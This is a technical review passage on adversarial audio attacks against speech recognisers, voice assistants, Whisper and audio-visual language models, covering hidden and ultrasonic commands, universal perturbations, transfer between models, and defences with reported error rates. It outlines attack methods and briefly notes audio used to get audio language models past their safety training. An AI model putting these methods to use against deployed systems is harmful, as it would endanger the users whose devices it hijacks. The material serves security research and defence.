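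An attacker can also prevent an assistant from responding at all. *Adversarial Music* (2019) describes music that made Alexa miss its wake word from 2.3 metres away. The effect disappeared when the researchers left simulated echoes out of the search.

Most playback tests take place indoors in fairly quiet conditions. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) is an exception, with tests on a busy street and inside a parked car.

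### Hidden and ultrasonic commands

Attackers had made voice assistants obey disguised commands before anyone made small perturbations work aloud. They used two other methods, which exploit different weaknesses.

A hidden voice command is a sound that a recogniser transcribes as speech but people hear as noise. The attacker makes it by distorting the command, keeping the features that the recogniser uses and removing those that help people understand it. Because there is no innocent recording to preserve, the sound can be as loud as ordinary speech. This probably explains why such commands worked when played aloud and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations didn't. However, people can hear the noise and may become suspicious.

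*ALIF* (2024), a later attack of this type, distorts synthetic speech. At 15 centimetres, its best success rates were 80% on an Amazon Echo and 58% on Microsoft's Cortana. A command counted as successful if any of ten plays worked. In a separate test in a bedroom with one loudspeaker, 6 of 7 commands worked on the Echo at 15 centimetres, but only 1 of 7 worked at 2 metres. On Cortana, all 7 worked at 15 centimetres and 4 worked at 2 metres. In a meeting room with stronger echoes, none worked on either system at 2 metres.

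Listeners who tried to transcribe the hidden commands got 80% of the words wrong on average, but native English speakers got only 55% wrong, so a native speaker nearby might understand part of a command.

Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone instead. The attacker transmits a command at frequencies above human hearing, and imperfections in the microphone turn it into an ordinary speech signal. The recogniser then transcribes that signal correctly, so training it to resist adversarial perturbations wouldn't help. Yuan and colleagues note that better microphones or filters can block these attacks, which also require special equipment near the target.

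*Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) compares 20 attacks and sorts them by whether people would find the sound inaudible, unintelligible or clear. These groups roughly correspond to ultrasonic commands, hidden commands and perturbed recordings, though the paper lists some noise-like commands as inaudible.

AI systems that accept sound directly face similar attacks. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) played unauthorised instructions while a user was speaking, some in a foreign language the user might not understand. The attacks could work from 2 to 5 metres away, though they generally weakened with distance. A defence cut the success rate of a high-frequency version from 70.55% to 2.32%.

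### Sound compared with photographs

Perturbed photographs seem to work better when printed than perturbed recordings do when played aloud, partly because the attacks have different goals. The printed pictures that did best in Kurakin and colleagues' test came from a simple untargeted attack, which only has to cause a wrong label. Making a speech recognizer output an exact sentence is much harder.

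Reverberation is still harder to deal with than the distortion from photographing a flat page straight on. Each point on the page appears at roughly one place in the photograph, and software can straighten the picture. In a room, each recorded value can contain echoes of thousands of earlier values from the played audio. Timing is also a problem when an attacker wants to alter someone else's live speech, because the perturbation has to arrive together with the right words. A perturbed song avoids this problem because the perturbation is already aligned with the song.

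Sound goes around obstacles, so an attacker can put a loudspeaker under a table or outside an open door, whereas a picture has to be in front of the camera. Yakura and Sakuma also point out that one broadcast could reach many devices at once. Distance and barriers still limit attacks, even those that use ordinary speech. *BarrierBypass* (2023) played undisguised commands to an Echo from behind physical barriers, and in one series the success rate fell from 87% at 0.1 metres to 28% at 4 metres.

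People nearby can also hear the attack. In Yakura and Sakuma's listening test, 32% to 56% of people noticed something abnormal, depending on the recording, but nobody made out the hidden phrase unprompted. According to the demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper*, an attack that hides commands in music, the commands become easier to understand once listeners know what they are. A bystander wouldn't normally know the command, but might notice the noise or the assistant's response.

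## Do voice attacks work on recognisers the attacker has never seen?

An attacker can fairly easily make an unfamiliar speech recogniser write the wrong words, but making it write a chosen sentence is much harder. In early tests, perturbations that produced a chosen sentence on one recogniser almost never produced it on another. They have begun to transfer more often because many current recognisers start from the same few pretrained models.

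### Near-identical recognisers

For their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They took 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on them with eleven target phrases, such as "open the door". This gave them 17,243 recordings that worked on the copy under attack. None of these produced its target phrase on any other copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts.

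Using the same seed for every copy didn't help. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even identical training produces different networks. PGD did no better, producing about 240,000 recordings that the attacked copy transcribed as the target with over 90% confidence, none of which transferred. A success rate of zero is striking, although these totals exaggerate the evidence because they include many versions of the same 98 clips.

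Some attacks did transfer when the target was close to the original. The researchers also aimed for the transcript that the recogniser already ranked second, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Of the louder, high-confidence perturbations, 40% transferred, compared with 6.5% of the quieter ones. For the third-ranked transcript, the figures fell to 31% and 3%. A completely different phrase is probably harder to transfer partly because many more characters have to come out right at once.

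Attack transfer may differ less between images and speech than these results suggest. On ImageNet, targeted attacks computed on a single surrogate also produced the intended label at most 4% of the time, and did better only when computed on several. The DeepSpeech experiment used one surrogate at a time, so it didn't test whether several would have helped.

In a follow-up, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, identify six factors that affect targeted transfer:

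- the type of input
- the use of MFCCs, a common kind of spectral feature
- the use of a recurrent network
- the type of output
- the size of the vocabulary
- the length of the sequence

Most of these factors distinguish speech recognisers from image classifiers. Recurrence may matter because a small difference between two recognisers in one frame can grow in later frames.

### What shared pretraining changes

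Some of the songs that CommanderSong, an early attack, had computed for Kaldi also worked on iFlytek, a commercial service, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had fine-tuned a public Kaldi model by training it further on its own data. Fine-tuning may leave much of a network's behaviour unchanged, including its weaknesses.

Many developers now build recognisers from models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which first learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound. This is called self-supervised learning. Developers then train the models to transcribe, using a smaller set of labelled speech. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023) demonstrates that targeted attacks can transfer between such recognisers, and concludes that self-supervised models are unusually vulnerable. An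 earlier preprint, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), makes the same argument.

A likely reason is that different networks learn similar features from large-scale pretraining. A perturbation that produces the features of "open the door" in one network would then produce similar ones in another. The DeepSpeech copies shared at most a random starting point, and each learned its features from scratch.

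*TransferBreaker* tests the effect of fine-tuning, though only with untargeted attacks. The researchers fine-tuned four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed perturbations using only the public originals, then tested them on the fine-tuned versions. The attack raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and it still transferred after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Keeping fine-tuned weights private therefore gives little protection if the original model is public.

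### Deleting the quiet parts of speech

An attacker who only wants to cause errors may not need a surrogate. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, target the processing before the network, and this processing is similar in most recognisers. One recogniser transcribed their altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida, which gave the attack its name.

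The attack splits a recording into its frequencies, deletes those weaker than a set threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If four frequencies have strengths of 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, a threshold of 2 deletes the last two. People hardly need the weak frequencies to understand speech, but recognisers seem to rely on them.

The attack searches for the right threshold by sending the rebuilt sound to the recogniser. It raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct and otherwise lowers it to preserve sound quality. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes at most 15 queries.

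The main test used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, and any wrong transcript counted as a success. On all five recognisers, including two from Google and one from Facebook, the attack succeeded on at least 85% of the words while the sound was still comprehensible by the researchers' measure. White noise was much less effective. Google's service transcribed only 35 of 100 words wrongly, and the recordings had an average quality score of 1.06, where 1 is the worst possible.

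Changing a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, could also disrupt the words that followed it. Vowels were the most vulnerable. The attacker can't choose which wrong words the recogniser produces, but the attack is meant for evading automated phone surveillance, which doesn't require that control. Some of the altered recordings still caused errors after being sent over a mobile network in a call.

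Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues report that recordings made for Google's telephone model transfer to the other recognisers 42% to 87% of the time, and those made for DeepSpeech 3% to 31% of the time. These rates are less reliable than they look because the researchers estimated them from distortion instead of running the recordings on the other recognisers. They counted a recording as transferring if it had at least as much distortion as the other recogniser's successful attacks had on average. More distortion makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

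The claim that the attack doesn't affect listeners is also doubtful. Sixty-one people transcribed a phone conversation in which the attack had altered some parts. Their accuracy was 90% on those parts and 98% on the rest. The researchers call this difference insignificant because they set a strict threshold of p < 0.01. The result, p = 0.024, would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the attack probably does make listeners get a few more words wrong.

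### Choosing the words without the weights

Attackers can make a recogniser accept a chosen command without access to its weights by using a hidden voice command, which sounds like noise to people. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) reports tests in which Google's and Bing's speech services each accepted 4 of 4 such commands, IBM's accepted 3 of 4 and Facebook's 2 of 4.

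Abdullah and colleagues estimate that hiding a chosen sentence in normal-sounding audio by querying the recogniser takes hundreds of thousands of queries per recording, and most commercial services charge for each query. FakeBob needed only a few thousand to imitate a chosen speaker, but it had numerical scores to guide it and the recogniser had only a short list of possible outputs. By 2020, query attacks on speech had produced a chosen output only when it was a single word or when the recogniser also revealed its probabilities.

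### One perturbation for any recording

An attacker can reuse a universal perturbation across clips instead of computing a new one for each, so it can also disrupt live speech. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) computed one for DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*. It lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker cuts it to fit shorter clips.

Their method goes through 5,000 training recordings one at a time. If the current perturbation v already disrupts a recording enough, the method moves on. Otherwise, it uses gradient steps to find a small change that raises the recording's CTC loss, adds that change to v, and limits the result to the maximum allowed size. It repeats this process until v works on enough recordings outside the training set.

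An attack succeeds if the character error rate exceeds 50%, measured against DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean clip. The recogniser's ordinary mistakes therefore don't count as successes. The researchers also tried the same perturbations on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network:

| Largest change (16-bit levels) | Average relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
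|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

Louder perturbations transfer better to other recognisers, even after success on DeepSpeech has levelled off. Similarly, ImageNet perturbations that were just large enough to work on the surrogate rarely worked on other models.

Much shorter universal sounds work on Whisper. The one in *Muting Whisper* imitates the model's end marker, which leaves the transcript empty. *Controlling Whisper*, by Raina and Gales (2024), shows that a short universal sound can make Whisper translate speech when the user has asked for a transcript. Both attacks produce a specific outcome, but neither makes Whisper write any sentence the attacker chooses.

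### When the sound misleads a model that can also see

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about videos using both picture and sound. With access to its weights, they computed one ten-second audio perturbation that repeats for as long as the video lasts. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 95.6% to 3.9% without changing the pictures. That is far worse than guessing, so the sound must be steering the model toward wrong answers, not just hiding useful information. The model's average confidence in its answers fell only from 93% to 85%.

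The perturbation was large, with about four times the power of the original sound. The budgets ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, for a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. The search started from a recording of bells. A listener would certainly notice something, even if it didn't sound like an attack.

Loudness alone doesn't explain the result. Hussain and colleagues tried six losses separately before combining them. The most effective pushed the output of the model's audio encoder away from its normal values. It changed 89% of the correct answers, with a perturbation about one and a half times as powerful as the original sound. Three others, which targeted the model's attention or internal states, produced perturbations nearly as loud but changed only 15% to 19%.

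The same comparison casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that Whisper responds mainly to the amount of distortion. The encoder perturbation raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 percentage points. A perturbation less than 1 dB quieter raised it by only 10 points, while the much louder combined perturbation raised it by 49.

Hussain and colleagues also report that their attacks transfer poorly. One trained on VideoLLaMA2 changed 4.6% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% of those from Qwen 3 Omni. But it changed only 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2 itself, so there was little to transfer. An attack trained longer with the same loss reached 93% on VideoLLaMA2 and would have been a better test of transfer.

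Other researchers have used perturbed sound to get audio language models past their safety training.

### Rebuilding speech from altered features

Most of these attacks add something to the waveform, and defenders have learned to look for it there. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, instead alter a learned description of the speech and generate a new recording from it:

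x′ = V( E(x) + δ )

E is WavLM, a self-supervised network that turns each short frame of sound into a list of features. V is a vocoder, a network that turns these features back into sound. Both stay fixed while the attack adjusts δ, whose norm may be at most a tenth of the norm of the clip's own feature vector.

The attack is untargeted. It lowers the probability that Whisper-small, the surrogate, gives to the correct transcript, and follows the gradient back through Whisper and the vocoder to the features. Two penalties discourage abrupt changes between frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz, to keep the result natural. The search runs for 50 steps and takes about ten seconds per clip.

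On LibriSpeech, the rebuilt clips raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.4%. When the researchers removed the attack's main loss, the error rate was only 6.6%, so rebuilding the speech alone explains little of the increase. The same clips produced error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 40% on one based on HuBERT. The last two use CTC instead of generating text token by token, and the older attacks mostly transferred poorly to them.

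Liao and colleagues argue that their attack transfers because different recognisers rely on similar acoustic and phonetic features. This fits the earlier findings on shared pretraining. Transfer still weakens as the target becomes less like the surrogate. In a small test, the attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker.

#### Is this still a small perturbation?

Rebuilt speech may not count as a small perturbation by the usual measures, because they compare waveforms sample by sample. Two identical tones sound the same even if one starts half a cycle later, yet the difference between their waveforms has twice the amplitude of either. A vocoder can shift waves in this way throughout a recording. The limit on δ applies to the features, so it can't be converted into an ℓ∞ budget or a relative loudness for the waveform.

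The definition also requires that people still perceive the original, and the attack does well on this. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked clips to be indistinguishable, and noticed no distortion in 92% of the attacked clips when they heard them alone. When they transcribed the attacked clips, their word error rate was 5.5%. Ten listeners are too few for a firm conclusion, but they could clearly still understand the words.

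It therefore seems reasonable to call this an adversarial perturbation in feature space, as long as nobody ranks it against waveform attacks as if both had the same size limit. Liao and colleagues tuned each attack to do the most damage while scoring at least 2.5 on three automatic measures of speech quality, rather than matching the attacks by size. That limit is lenient, since the clean clips scored between 3.1 and 3.8.

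### Defences, and attackers who know about them

Defenders can train the recogniser on attacked recordings, clean each recording before transcription, or try to detect attacks. Liao and colleagues tested several versions of the first two approaches on Whisper-small. WaveGuard transforms the recording to disrupt any perturbation, AudioPure adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, and the low-pass filter deletes high frequencies. These are the word error rates on LibriSpeech:

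| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training, four versions | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| PGD | 61% | 8–10% | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| VMI-FGSM, sign steps designed to transfer | 79% | 30–39% | 42% | 55% | 42% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Altered features | 75% | 67–71% | 68% | 57% | 71% |

The muting sound was the most damaging attack on the undefended model but also among the easiest to stop, probably because it depends on imitating one marker precisely. The feature attack was the only one that none of the defences in the table contained.

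The low figures for the older attacks don't prove that the defences are strong, because the researchers computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small. An attacker with a copy of the defended model could recompute the muting sound or run PGD against the new weights. The feature attack was also computed without the defended model, which makes its results more worrying.

#### Detecting an attack

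One detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Ordinary speech gives similar text both times, while many perturbations work only when the recording is transcribed whole. The detector reportedly scored 0.936 against the attacks its designers tried, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.527 against the Kenansville attack, which deletes faint frequencies. This damages each moment of speech separately, so the first half's transcript probably contains much the same errors with or without the second half. Adversarial training didn't stop this attack either, and made recognition slightly more robust but considerably less accurate.

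Other detectors check whether a voice comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues highlight one that works from up to five metres away and resists attackers who know about it. It can't protect a service that accepts audio files, because an attacker can submit a file without playing it aloud.

#### Training against the public model

*TransferBreaker* also proposes a defence and tests it against an attacker who knows how it works. Standard adversarial training computes perturbations on the model being trained. This defence instead computes many of them on the public original, on the reasoning that an outsider would have to use that model, and computes the rest by combining gradients from both models. A further penalty keeps the new model's internal representation of an attacked clip close to the public model's representation of the clean one.

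Across all four models and three languages, this reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. On clean speech, the error rate rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

An attacker who knows the method can apply it to the same public model with other training data, and then compute perturbations on the resulting copy. The researchers tested this on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese. The table gives average word error rates over those six combinations:

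| Training | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on a defended copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 91% | not reported |
| Perturbations from the public model only | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| Full TransferBreaker method | 16% | 24% | 43% |

Training only on perturbations from the public model looks slightly better than the full method until the attacker adapts to the defence. The full method then does better, but the recogniser still gets more than 40% of words wrong. The attacker needs the public model, some speech in the right language and a description of the defence, but no queries and no access to the company's data.
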